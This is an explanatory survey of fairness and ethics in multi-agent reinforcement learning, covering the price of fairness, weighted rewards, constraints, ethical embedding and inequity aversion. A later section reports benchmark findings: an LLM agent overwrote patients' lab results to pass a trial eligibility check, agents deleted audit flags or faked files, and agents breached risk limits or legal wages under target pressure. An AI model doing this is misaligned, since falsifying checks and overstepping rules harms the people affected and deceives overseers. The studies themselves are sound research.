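La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, address this with *protected attributes*, characteristics that shouldn't put an agent at a disadvantage. Their example is being driven by a human, since self-driving cars may be better at finding routes and coordinating with each other. They adapt three tests from research on bias in machine learning:

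- *Demographic parity* requires agents that differ only in the protected attribute to have the same expected reward.
- *Counterfactual fairness* requires each agent's expected reward to stay the same if the protected attribute is switched and everything else is left alone.
- *Conditional statistical parity* makes the first comparison only among agents that share some legitimate reason for getting more or less, such as a car's top speed.

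Whether an outcome is fair depends largely on which reasons for unequal results count as legitimate. Suppose 100 self-driving cars have live traffic data and take an average of 20 minutes to reach a hospital. Of 100 human drivers, 20 have the same data and average 21 minutes, while the other 80 don't and average 25. Human drivers are then 4.2 minutes slower overall, but only 1 minute slower when they have the data. If access to traffic data is a legitimate reason for arriving sooner, the relevant gap is 1 minute and the outcome is nearly fair. If lacking the data is part of the disadvantage, the relevant gap is 4.2 minutes.

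In their counterfactual test, La Malfa and colleagues keep each car's policy the same when they switch its attribute, so the test can't detect a disadvantage that comes from human drivers choosing worse routes. Their numerical measures also let positive and negative differences between agents cancel out. If one human driver is 5 minutes worse off than a comparable self-driving car and another is 5 minutes better off, the measure is zero.

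As a remedy, La Malfa and colleagues mention changing the environment, for example by reserving lanes for human drivers, but they haven't yet tested such measures in experiments. A reserved lane could also slow down everyone else, which raises the question of how much performance we would give up for fairness.

### The price of fairness

The *price of fairness* is the share of the highest possible total that is lost by choosing a fairer outcome:

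$$\text{price of fairness} = 1 - \frac{\text{total payoff under the fair rule}}{\text{highest possible total payoff}}.$$

In the server example, the second schedule loses $4/22$, or 18 per cent, of the highest possible total, and the third loses $8/22$, or 36 per cent. Bertsimas and colleagues also define a *price of efficiency*, the share of the highest possible minimum that a schedule loses. The first schedule leaves the worst-off agent with 1 job when 4 were possible, so its price of efficiency is 75 per cent. The second schedule's is 25 per cent.

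In 2011 the same three researchers worked out how high the price of fairness can go. For $n$ agents, they found that it is at most

$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n} \ \text{ for the product rule, and } \ 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \ \text{ for the minimum rule.}$$

Cao and colleagues later showed that the limit for the product rule is often slightly too high, and calculated the exact one.

| Agents | Product rule, 2011 limit | Product rule, exact limit | Minimum rule |
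|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |

Suppose two agents share one hour on a server. The first needs half an hour to finish its work, and the second needs the full hour. If we count a finished workload as 1, the highest total is 1.5, with the first agent finishing everything and the second finishing half. Under the minimum rule they get 20 and 40 minutes, so each finishes two thirds. The total falls to 1.33, a loss of 11.1 per cent, which equals the limit in the table. Fairness lowers the total here because it moves time from an agent that finishes more of its work per minute to one that finishes less.

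The product rule gives each agent half an hour, which does not reduce performance in this case. The rule reduces performance most, by 6.7 per cent, when the first agent needs about 44 minutes.

### Why the three schedules cost more than the limits

The server example's 18 and 36 per cent are above the limits for three agents because the example breaks two assumptions behind those limits. The limits assume that agents can get any average of the possible outcomes by taking turns or drawing lots, and that every agent has the same best possible payoff.

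Mixing the two schedules is enough to bring the product rule back within its limit. The best mixture uses the first schedule about one night in five and the second on the other nights. The agents then average 9.6, 6.6 and 2.6 jobs a night, and the loss in total jobs falls from 18 to about 15 per cent.

Mixing doesn't help the minimum rule, because the third agent does worse under both of the other schedules. The rule loses so much because the agents' best payoffs differ widely, at 12, 9 and 4. If we measure each payoff as a share of the agent's best, the schedules' totals are 2.25, 2.17 and 1.97. The minimum rule now selects the second schedule, whose total is less than 4 per cent below the highest. But this rescaling is legitimate only if the original scales were arbitrary. If a job is worth the same whoever finishes it, the loss really is 36 per cent.

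Cao and colleagues show that the limits on the loss rise as the agents' best payoffs become more unequal. With best payoffs of 12, 9 and 4, the product rule could reduce the total payoff by up to 32 per cent. If one agent could gain vastly more than the other two, the reduction could be nearly two thirds.

### What fairness cost in air traffic

Bertsimas and colleagues tested these rules with records of about 4,000 flights a day by four airlines at 54 US airports. In bad weather, the regulator assigns scarce slots in the order of the original schedule. A computer model can find an assignment with less delay, but some airlines may benefit more than others. The table shows how many minutes of delay each rule would have saved on 13 May 2005, counting each minute of delay in the air as 1.5 minutes.

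| Rule | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 | Airline 4 | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 990 | 990 | 2,250 | 4,230 | 0% |
| Alpha-fair, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 802.5 | 862.5 | 862.5 | 1,492.5 | 4,020 | 5.0% |
| Product | 892.5 | 922.5 | 922.5 | 1,215 | 3,952.5 | 6.6% |
| Minimum | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 967.5 | 3,870 | 8.5% |

The sum rule saves Airline 1 nothing. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 reduces the total savings by 5 per cent and gives that airline 83 per cent of the largest saving that every airline could be guaranteed. The minimum rule reduces the total savings by 8.5 per cent, or 360 minutes, which is small compared with the nearly 47,000 minutes of delay to the four airlines' flights that day.

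Fairness reduced the savings much more when the researchers counted passengers' delay instead of flights' delay. The minimum rule then reduced the savings by 31 per cent on that day and 27 per cent on a second day, compared with 8.5 and 5.6 per cent when they counted flights' delay. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so saving each airline the same number of passenger-minutes meant favouring flights with fewer passengers. The flights and storms were the same in both calculations, so the three- to fivefold difference came from the choice of what to measure.

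Bertsimas and colleagues advise a manager with four parties to choose $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 2, or else to maximize either the sum of the parties' utilities or the utility of the worst-off party. Above 2, their worst-case bound on the efficiency lost to fairness hardly rises, so there is little efficiency left to protect. Choosing by the worst case is sensible when nobody can predict the next storm, but it is more cautious than necessary when the parties are similar, as the flight figures show.

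### Ramp meters and drivers' pay

Motorway ramp meters are traffic lights that hold cars on the slip road so that the main road keeps moving. They save time for people already on the motorway but delay those waiting to join. In autumn 2000, after drivers complained about the waits, Minnesota switched off about 430 meters around Minneapolis and St Paul for several weeks. The state's evaluation found that without them the motorways carried 9 per cent less traffic and peak-time crashes rose by 26 per cent. David Levinson and Lei Zhang later found that the meters had helped long trips more than short ones, so the complaint about fairness had some basis.

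Minnesota brought the meters back with a maximum wait of four minutes on ordinary ramps. This is close to the minimum rule, since it limits how badly any driver can do. The experiment measured how much traffic performance fell with no meters at all, which is probably much more than it falls with the four-minute limit.

In ride-hailing, the effect of fairness on service depends on the number of drivers. *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (2021) compared several objectives for assigning shared rides. With 50 drivers, aiming for fairness between drivers also increased the share of riders who got a ride, both overall and in the worst-served neighbourhood, probably because drivers took shorter, cheaper trips and so could serve more people. With 200 drivers, both shares were highest under the standard objective of serving as many requests as possible.

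The fairness objective narrowed the spread of drivers' incomes by lowering incomes across the board, and the lowest-paid drivers didn't earn more. This can happen whenever a designer minimises the gap between agents instead of maximising a welfare function. A measure of the gap alone ranks payoffs of 4, 4 and 4 above 5, 5 and 4, although nobody is better off under the first. All four functions in the server example rank 5, 5 and 4 at least as high as the first.

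A platform's "highest possible total" can depend on unfair treatment. Xu and Xu (2020), in *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare*, model riders who cancel more often when the platform assigns them a driver of a particular gender, age or race. Suppose riders accept one driver 95 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent of the time, only because of these traits. If each driver gets 50 requests worth $10 each, they earn $475 and $400. To equalise their incomes, the platform can send about 46 requests to the first driver and 54 to the second, so that each earns about $434. Total income falls by less than 1 per cent. Comparing the two totals counts this loss as a cost of fairness, even though it results from the riders' prejudice.

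## How can one system weigh ethics and fairness against its task?

Suppose a company runs a pavement delivery robot that should be fast without getting in people's way. The company gives each trip two scores out of 10, one for the task, measured by speed, and one for consideration towards pedestrians. Its engineers have found three policies.

| Policy | Task | Consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Push through | 10 | 0 |
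| Slow down near people | 7 | 4 |
| Stop for everyone | 4 | 10 |

None of the three beats another on both scores, so the company has to decide how much speed to give up and express that decision in a form the robot can learn from. A systematic review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), found that many researchers add ethics as an extra reward alongside the reward for the task. Others treat it as a constraint, penalising unethical behaviour without rewarding ethical behaviour.

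### Weighted sums

The simplest method multiplies consideration by a weight $w$ and adds it to the task score:

$$\text{score} = \text{task} + w \times \text{consideration}.$$

Engineers call this *scalarisation*, because it turns several numbers into one. The three policies score $10$, $7 + 4w$ and $4 + 10w$. The middle policy beats the first only if $w$ is above 0.75, and beats the third only if $w$ is below 0.5. No weight meets both conditions, so the middle policy never has the highest weighted sum. It comes closest at $w = 0.6$, where it scores 9.4 and the other two score 10.

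An engineer who tries different weights will see the robot switch from pushing through to stopping for everyone, and may wrongly conclude that no compromise exists. More training won't help, because the formula rules the compromise out. The company also has to adjust $w$ whenever it changes the scale of either score.

### Limits with a learned penalty

The company could instead ask for the fastest policy with a consideration score of at least 4, which would be the middle policy of the three.

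A standard learning program needs a single reward, so engineers often turn such a limit into a penalty and let the training adjust its size. This size is called a *Lagrange multiplier*, written $\lambda$, and the robot trains on $\text{task} + \lambda \times (\text{consideration} - 4)$. The training repeats three steps:

1. The robot trains for a while with the current $\lambda$.
2. The program measures the robot's average consideration.
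3. It raises $\lambda$ if the average is below 4 and lowers it if the average is above 4:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(4 - \text{average consideration})\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size.

Nobody has to guess the weight any more, but the robot is still training on a weighted sum at every moment. While $\lambda$ is below 0.6, the robot pushes through, so $\lambda$ rises by $4\eta$ at each update. When $\lambda$ is above 0.6, the robot stops for everyone, so $\lambda$ falls by $6\eta$. If the robot adapts immediately, it spends 60 per cent of its training pushing through and 40 per cent stopping for everyone, and it never settles on the middle policy.

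The company could copy this pattern by tossing a coin weighted 60/40 before each trip. The robot would then average 7.6 for the task and 4 for consideration, which is better than the middle policy's 7 and 4. But every trip would be either inconsiderate or slow, and a pedestrian whom the robot pushes aside on one trip gains nothing when it stops for somebody else on another.

"At least 4 on average" therefore favours the coin, and "at least 4 on every trip" favours the middle policy. An average is a reasonable standard for something like noise, which adds up over a week, but a poor one for near-collisions.

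### Orders of priority

Under a strict order of priority, the robot maximises consideration first and uses the task score only to break ties, so it stops for everyone. It would do so even if the engineers found a policy that scored 10 for the task and 9.9 for consideration, because the smallest gain in consideration outweighs any loss in the task score.

A threshold makes the order less extreme. If consideration counts only up to 4, the first policy falls short and the other two tie, so the robot chooses the one with the higher task score, which is to slow down near people. But a small change in the threshold can change the result abruptly. At 4.1, the robot has to stop for everyone, and its task score drops from 7 to 4.

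Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, use a smoothed version of this rule and apply it to each episode, meaning one complete run of a game. If an episode earns $R$ points and includes $v$ violations when $k$ are allowed, its value is

$$u = \frac{R}{1 + e^{-12(k + 0.5 - v)}} - v.$$

If one violation is allowed, an episode that earns 34 points is worth about 33 with one violation and about −2 with two. A good episode can't make up for a bad one. The agent must also track its violations, because its best action depends on how many it has already committed.

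Singh and colleagues compared this rule with other methods in Craftax, a survival game. In one test, killing a harmless animal counted as a violation, although it was an easy way to get food. An agent with no ethical training scored 37.1 and killed in 95 per cent of episodes. Every method could bring the killing close to zero, with a drop of about 16 per cent in the score. On average, the methods offered much the same trade-off between score and killing, but they differed in individual episodes.

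| Method | Average score | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Learned penalty, limit of 0.5 on average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Comparison with the weighted-sum agent makes the per-episode limit look better than it is. The weighted-sum agent killed about 1.8 times as often overall as the agent with the per-episode limit, so much of its bad result may come from a low weight. The learned-penalty agent is a closer match, and the difference between it and the per-episode agent is small. The difference was much larger in a test that limited how much wood the agent could cut. There, the per-episode agent had more than one violation in 10 per cent of episodes and the learned-penalty agent in 55 per cent, at similar scores. The size of the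 benefit is uncertain because each setting had only three training runs, one of which collapsed in the wood test.

### Letting a person choose

Weights, limits and priorities all require a decision before training. Engineers can instead train policies for many different trade-offs, discard any that aren't Pareto-optimal, and let a person choose from the rest. The company would see that giving up the first 3 points of speed gains 4 points of consideration, and giving up the next 3 gains another 6.

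If the engineers generate the policies by trying different weights, the middle policy will be missing from the list. The list also gets long when there are many goals. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that multi-objective learning finds the efficient trade-offs but doesn't settle which one to deploy, so somebody still has to choose. For the delivery robot, that person would probably be a company employee, not a pedestrian.

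Siddique and colleagues apply this approach to fairness between several parties. They train one neural network that takes the weights as input, so a user can change them without retraining. It ranks outcomes by the generalised Gini function, which gives the worst-off party the largest weight. A second version also tracks what each party has received so far, and a third adds random choice.

Counting what each party has already received can reverse a decision. Suppose one party has received 10 and the other nothing, and the agent can now give 5 to each or 10 to the second party. The agent scores each option by adding 0.8 times the smaller amount to 0.2 times the larger. If it ignores the past, sharing equally scores 5 and giving everything to the second party scores 2. If it counts the past, the totals are 15 and 5 or 10 and 10, so sharing equally scores 7 and giving everything to the second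 party scores 10.

The researchers tested the new methods on three simulated benchmarks. The agent protects both sea otters and the abalone they eat in one, collects gold, gems and stones evenly in another, and divides advertising among seven products in the third. The new methods had the highest Gini scores in all three. The researchers also measured hypervolume, which reflects how good and how varied a set of policies is. The version with both additions beat the best earlier method by 39 per cent in the collecting task. Its lead in the other two was 3 per cent or less, which is within the variation between runs. Fairness therefore didn't reduce the range of good policies, at least in these small problems.

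The random version has the same weakness as the coin, because the theory behind it judges fairness by long-run averages. If the delivery robot pushed through on 37.5 per cent of trips and stopped for everyone on the rest, it would average 6.25 on both goals, but every trip would score 4 or less on one of them.

Siddique and colleagues also argue that the fairest policy always maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' rewards. That is true only if the agent may mix policies at random. If it must choose one of three policies that give two parties rewards of (10, 0), (4.5, 4.5) and (0, 10), the second has the highest Gini score (4.5, against 2 for the others) but doesn't maximize any weighted sum.

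### Finding the smallest sufficient weight

Sometimes a system should not compromise between ethics and its task. A robot that a company sends to buy something should never steal it, however much time that saves. A weighted sum can handle such cases if the ethical weight is large enough. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) shows how to calculate that weight, using a method called *ethical embedding*.

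In their example, an agent finds rubbish blocking its way. It gets 20 points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step before that. It loses 10 if it throws the rubbish at another agent and gains 10 if it puts the rubbish in a bin. The table shows the totals for three policies after discounting, which reduces the reward for using the bin to 2.4.

| Policy | Own goal | Penalties | Praise | Best if the ethical weight is |
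|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Avoid the other agent but ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Use the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The method has three steps:

1. Find every policy that is best for some ethical weight.
2. Among these, identify the one with the highest ethical total.
3. Calculate the weight at which it draws level with each rival, and choose a weight just above the largest of these.

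Using the bin becomes as good as ignoring it at a weight of $(2.27 - 0.59)/2.4 = 0.7$, and as good as throwing the rubbish at a weight of $(4.67 - 0.59)/12.4 = 0.33$. The researchers therefore set the weight to 0.71, and an agent trained with it learned to use the bin. They chose the smallest weight that works to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning, according to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).

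Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a large enough weight on ethics always exists. An unethical policy has a lower ethical total than an ethical one by definition, so it scores lower overall once the weight is high enough. If random policies are left out, there are only finitely many to compare, so one weight can be high enough for all of them. In a later version for two agents, *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, ethical behaviour reduced each agent's own reward by 6 per cent.

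The proof assumes somebody has already written the right ethical rewards, which is arguably the harder problem. It also assumes that a single policy can be best at both avoiding violations and doing good deeds. Suppose breaking one rule carries a penalty of 10 but allows two good deeds worth 20. The method gives penalties and praise the same weight, so breaking the rule gives the higher total. The theorem doesn't apply here, because no policy is best at both.

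At any weight above 0.6, the delivery robot stops for everyone. To get the middle policy, the company would have to change the ethical reward so that consideration above 4 on a trip earns nothing extra. The three policies would then score $10$, $7 + 4w$ and $4 + 4w$, and the robot would choose the middle one at any weight above 0.75. The coin would also lose its advantage, because a very considerate trip could no longer make up for a rude one.

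### Principles from moral philosophy

In *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate (2025) looks to normative ethics, the study of how to tell right from wrong, for the content of such rewards. In a survey, Woodgate and Ajmeri identified 21 principles that computer scientists have built into AI systems.

These principles can lead to different choices in ordinary situations. Suppose the delivery robot can wait on a kerb ramp, delaying one wheelchair user by 60 seconds, or in the middle of the pavement, delaying 30 pedestrians by 3 seconds each. Minimising total delay means choosing the ramp, because the total is 60 seconds there and 90 on the pavement. *Maximin*, another name for the minimum rule, means choosing the pavement, because nobody there is delayed by more than 3 seconds. Explicit principles allow the company to say which one the robot followed, and the wheelchair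 user to object to it.

Woodgate and colleagues built learning agents that follow maximin and others that combine several principles. In simple simulations of berry harvesting, groups of maximin agents had fairer outcomes and higher overall welfare than groups without the principle. Groups that combined principles were fairer and more sustainable than groups that followed only one. Woodgate reports that different ways of combining principles may suit different situations, and choosing among them is much like choosing weights. Woodgate also warns that building in a single moral doctrine may impose it on people who reasonably reject it.

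### Can a system game a fairness measure?

All these methods need a number that stands for ethics or fairness, and a system may be able to raise the number without behaving any better. If the company measures how considerate the robot is by its average distance from pedestrians, the robot can raise that average by taking detours through empty streets and still push through crowds.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of behaviour in LLM agents. In one simulated job, an agent had to recruit patients for a clinical trial, with a target of 50 a day. The rules allowed only patients who met the medical criteria. Only 30 qualified, so one model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25, calling them data entry errors, so that the automatic eligibility check would accept those patients.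 In other jobs, agents deleted audit flags or created dummy files to pass a check.

Measures can also mislead when no system is exploiting them. In Siddique and colleagues' collecting task, two earlier methods looked fair by a common measure of inequality but performed poorly overall. Singh and colleagues tried learning an ethics score from examples, but in one test no example contained more than one violation. The learned score then sometimes ranked an episode with three violations above one with a single violation.

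Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat ethical rules as limits on which strategies they may consider, rather than as penalties to trade against success. That would help with an agent that decides a violation is worth it, but less so when the limit depends on a faulty check, as it did in the clinical trial.

Better measurement can fix some of this. Craftax records each kind of creature only once per episode, so an agent that killed ten cows would look the same as one that killed one. Singh and colleagues counted every death instead. Woodgate recommends giving priority to the experience of the people a system affects, and pedestrians would soon notice problems that an average distance misses. The risk of gaming is a good reason to check a measure in these ways, but not to drop it, because without any measure of consideration, training would select the policy that pushes ahead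 regardless of others.

### How LLM agents handle conflicting goals

People usually give an LLM agent a target and some rules in ordinary words, without saying how to weigh one against the other. The trade-off then shows only in what the agent does.

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models on 828 economic decisions, such as trading shares and setting wages. The models broke a rule in 8.5 to 40.6 per cent of their actions. One test limited how much of a risky asset an agent could hold. No model exceeded the limit when the user asked it to, but when the user only set a target for returns, two models exceeded it more than 90 per cent of the time and two others more than 30 per cent. Across the whole benchmark, however, six of the eight models broke rules more often when the user asked them to.

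The researchers also raised the target every ten rounds. In the investment test, all eight models obeyed the limit for the first ten rounds. Once no lawful trade could meet the target, they broke the limit in 87.5 per cent of decisions on average. None broke it when the target stayed at its first level. In the wage test, the final cost target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Three models never paid less than the minimum, while the other five paid less in 47 to 100 per cent of the final decisions. Ling and colleagues note that a monitor looking for a gradual rise in violations would usually detect the problem too late.

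Making the target sound less absolute does not reliably stop models from breaking the rules. Li and colleagues gave 12 models two versions of each of 40 jobs, one that demanded the result and one that only made it attractive. In 109 cases a model broke the rules in both versions of a job, in 50 only when the instructions demanded the result, and in 30 only under the softer wording. Neither study tested telling an agent plainly that it may miss the target.

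Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of these violations. When Li and colleagues asked the models to judge their own conduct, seven of the eleven that had broken rules called at least 82 per cent of their violations unethical. The setting also mattered, as agents manipulated data in 67 per cent of runs when preparing a journal article but misbehaved in only 4.5 per cent of runs when doing a very similar job for a grant application. Such behaviour isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs. But newer models weren't reliably better, as violations fell in five model families and rose in four. AI models judged all of these runs, without human checks.

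Limiting the length of an LLM's answer can change how it balances fairness against efficiency. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) had models allocate resources and found that their allocations became more efficient and less fair when they had to answer briefly. DeepSeek-V3's fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45.

Models also differ in what they call fair. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), both people and models were most likely to accept *envy-free* divisions, in which nobody would prefer someone else's share. GPT-5.6-Terra was the most extreme model, accepting every envy-free division and almost none that met only certain weaker standards, such as giving each person at least what they could guarantee by dividing the goods and choosing last. But an envy-free division doesn't always exist. If two people have to divide a bike and a lamp, and both would much rather have the bike, whoever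 doesn't get it will envy the other. An agent that accepts only envy-free divisions would reject every option and need another rule to choose one.

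## How can separately trained agents be brought to fair outcomes?

Suppose three delivery robots share a pavement. If one company owns all three, it can train them as a team, with a single reward that depends on how well each one does. If rival companies own them, each robot has its own reward.

Researchers often train rival agents as a team by having them share rewards. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) object in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the setting more cooperative without making the agents themselves more cooperative, and that a selfish agent can exploit agents that give up their own goals. They add that a carmaker can choose the rewards for its cars but not for its passengers.

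Most of the experiments below use two simple video games, both social dilemmas. In Cleanup, an agent earns a point for each apple it picks, but apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more unpicked apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area the agents have stripped bare.

The usual measure of inequality is the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when all agents get the same and approaches 1 when one agent out of many gets everything. In the server example, the schedule of 12, 9 and 1 jobs scores 0.33, and the schedule of 5, 5 and 4 scores 0.05.

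### Training a team on one fair objective

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a team to maximise the alpha-fair welfare of its members' returns, meaning their expected total rewards. Training scores each action by how much it would change every agent's return, and multiplies each change by a weight:

$$\text{weight of agent } j = \frac{1}{(\nu + V_j)^{\alpha}},$$

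where $V_j$ is the agent's current return and $\nu$ is a small constant that keeps the weight finite when the return is zero.

Suppose three agents have returns of 12, 9 and 1, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\nu$ is small enough to ignore. An action that lowers the first agent's return by 2 points and raises the third agent's by 1 point lowers the sum. But the weights divide each change by that agent's return, so the action scores $-2/12 + 1/1 \approx 0.83$ and training makes it more likely.

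The agents update their policies one at a time, in a random order, and each takes into account the changes earlier agents have just made. In the merge game, when both cars are yielding, each can work out that going instead would raise the total from 0 to 4. They would crash if both switched at once, but when they update in turn, the second car takes into account that the first now goes, so it keeps yielding. Each update also includes a penalty for moving far from the old policy, because the estimates are reliable only close to it. An agent that can't find an improvement keeps its current policy.

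Xu and colleagues prove that the team's objective never falls under this procedure, and that the policies approach a Nash equilibrium. But each agent's payoff in this equilibrium is the team's welfare, so the theorem guarantees only that no agent could raise that welfare by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. In Garrido-Merchán's game with three actions, two agents meet this condition when both pick the third action and get 4 each, although they could get 10.

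The proof also requires exact calculations, a full view of the environment, finitely many states and actions, and rewards that are positive and bounded. The need for positive rewards rules out crash penalties. Adding a constant to every payoff would make them positive, but it could change which outcome the product rule selects.

In practice the method uses neural networks, which only approximate the procedure in the proof. In Harvest, the fair teams picked slightly more apples than teams trained on the sum, and divided them more equally. In Cleanup they were fairer but hardly more productive. An older fair method with no such guarantee matched or beat this one in parts of Harvest and seemed better in Cleanup, so the guarantee hasn't yet led to better results.

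Training also became unstable when $\alpha$ was above 1. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and the $\nu$ of 0.1 used in the Harvest tests, an agent with a return of 0 gets about 2,850 times the weight of an agent with a return of 20, so the whole team's training depends on whichever agent is learning worst.

The same four researchers had earlier reported a much larger benefit from fairness in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026), in which seven agents played Cleanup. A team trained on the sum levelled off near 40 apples per game, and only two of its agents learned to pick apples. Its Gini coefficient was near 0.8, close to the maximum of 0.86 for seven agents. A team trained on the product rule reached about 120 apples, and its members all got similar amounts.

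This doesn't mean that fairness never lowers the total. A team that really maximised the sum would pick at least as many apples as any other, so the 40 apples reflect a failure of training. Each agent received credit for everyone's apples, so it had the same trouble learning as Akman and colleagues' altruistic cars. When the later experiments used stronger training methods for the sum, the fair teams' lead in Cleanup nearly disappeared.

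### Penalties for being ahead or behind

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, let each agent keep its own reward but made unequal results unpleasant for it. They adapted a formula from behavioural economics:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{k_{\text{behind}}}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{k_{\text{ahead}}}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

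Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $n$ is the number of agents. The researchers describe the two penalties as simple models of envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with $k_{\text{behind}} = 5$ and $k_{\text{ahead}} = 0.05$. The table applies these values to three agents with rewards of 10, 6 and 2.

| Own reward | Penalty for being behind | Penalty for being ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
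| 10 | 0 | 0.3 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.1 | −4.1 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | −28 |

In both games, agents can fine each other. Suppose the poorest agent can give up 1 point to remove 4 from the richest. The rewards change from 10, 6 and 2 to 6, 6 and 1, and the poorest agent's result rises from −28 to −24. That agent therefore benefits from punishing, even though it has fewer points and the group's total falls from 18 to 13.

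The penalty for being ahead is only 0.05 in the table, but it applies at every step of the games, so it accumulates. Agents rarely earn points at the same moment, so they compare running totals that fade over time. If the totals fade by 5 per cent per step, the lead from one extra apple, summed over all steps, comes to 20. Multiplied by 0.05, that gives a total penalty of 1, which cancels the value of the apple.

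These penalties also solve a timing problem. In Harvest, the damage from picking too much appears long afterwards, so a learning agent has trouble connecting it with the cause. The penalties give earlier feedback because they depend on a rival's growing lead, which is visible immediately.

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents, and ordinary selfish learners failed in both Harvest and Cleanup. In Harvest, the penalty for being behind greatly improved the group's results even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent punished the others for picking too much. In Cleanup this penalty didn't help, but the penalty for being ahead did. That penalty works only if enough agents have it, because it restrains only the agents that have it.

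### How altruistic should an agent be?

An altruism coefficient, $a$, is a simpler way to make an agent count other agents' payoffs. The agent maximises its own payoff plus $a$ times everyone else's, so an agent with $a = 0$ is selfish and one with $a = 1$ is fully altruistic. With two agents, $a$ is the tangent of the social value orientation (SVO) angle.

Xu and colleagues apply the coefficient to the logarithms of payoffs, which turns full altruism into the product rule. They calculate how much altruism makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma:

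$$a \geq \frac{\log(T/R)}{\log(R/S)},$$

where $R$ is the payoff for mutual cooperation, $T$ is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ is that cooperator's payoff. In the earlier example $S$ was 0, which has no logarithm. Adding 1 to every payoff gives $T = 6$, $R = 4$ and $S = 1$, and the threshold is 0.29. Adding 10 instead would raise it to 0.55, so the number depends on where one puts zero.

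Reaching the threshold doesn't rule out mutual defection. With 1 added, mutual defection gives each agent 2, and it remains an equilibrium until $a$ reaches 0.63. Two agents with $a = 0.4$ could settle on either outcome.

In Cleanup, the most productive group had $a = 0.7$. Groups with $a = 0.2$ did less well because their members were less inclined to clean. Full altruism produced the fewest apples and the least equal division, although the Gini coefficients of all groups were low, between about 0.05 and 0.2. With a second, less stable training method, $a = 0.5$ worked best.

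Xu and colleagues admit that seven agents were too few to make apples scarce. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether agents share the cleaning than of whether they share scarce apples.

### When an agent's own interest conflicts with the group's

A fixed coefficient treats an agent that is doing well the same as one that is doing badly. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, make the balance depend on who is behind. Each agent calculates two *gradients*, which are the directions in which to change its policy to raise its own return and the group's average return. It then follows these steps:

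1. If the two directions are compatible, it uses a weighted average of them.
2. If they conflict and the agent's return is below the average, it follows its own direction, minus the part that would lower the average.
3. If they conflict and the agent's return is above the average, it follows the group's direction, minus the part that would lower its own return.

Suppose a policy in Cleanup has two settings, one for how much the agent picks and one for how much it cleans. The agent's own return rises fastest in the direction (3, 1), and the average return rises fastest in the direction (−1, 1). The two directions conflict because their dot product, $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 1$, is negative. An agent that is behind moves in the direction (2, 2), so it picks and cleans more. An agent that is ahead moves in the direction (−0.4, 1.2), so it picks a little less and cleans more.

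Kim and Sycara prove that neither return falls if the steps are small enough, and that each agent's return approaches the average if conflicts keep occurring. If every agent uses the method, they all end up with the same return. However, a finite step in a direction that is neutral for one return can still lower that return slightly. The proof also considers a change to one agent's policy, while in practice all the agents learn at once, which is how the two cars in the merge game crash.

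The researchers tested the method in three games, with four runs each. They gave some agents in Cleanup and Harvest better starting positions. In the third game, a green and a red agent collect coins worth 1 point each, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Fifteen out of 16 coins are green. The table shows the Gini coefficients.

| Training method | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
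|---|---|---|---|
| Own return only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Average return only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Fixed weighting of both directions | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| PCGrad (removes conflicts, ignores who is behind) | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
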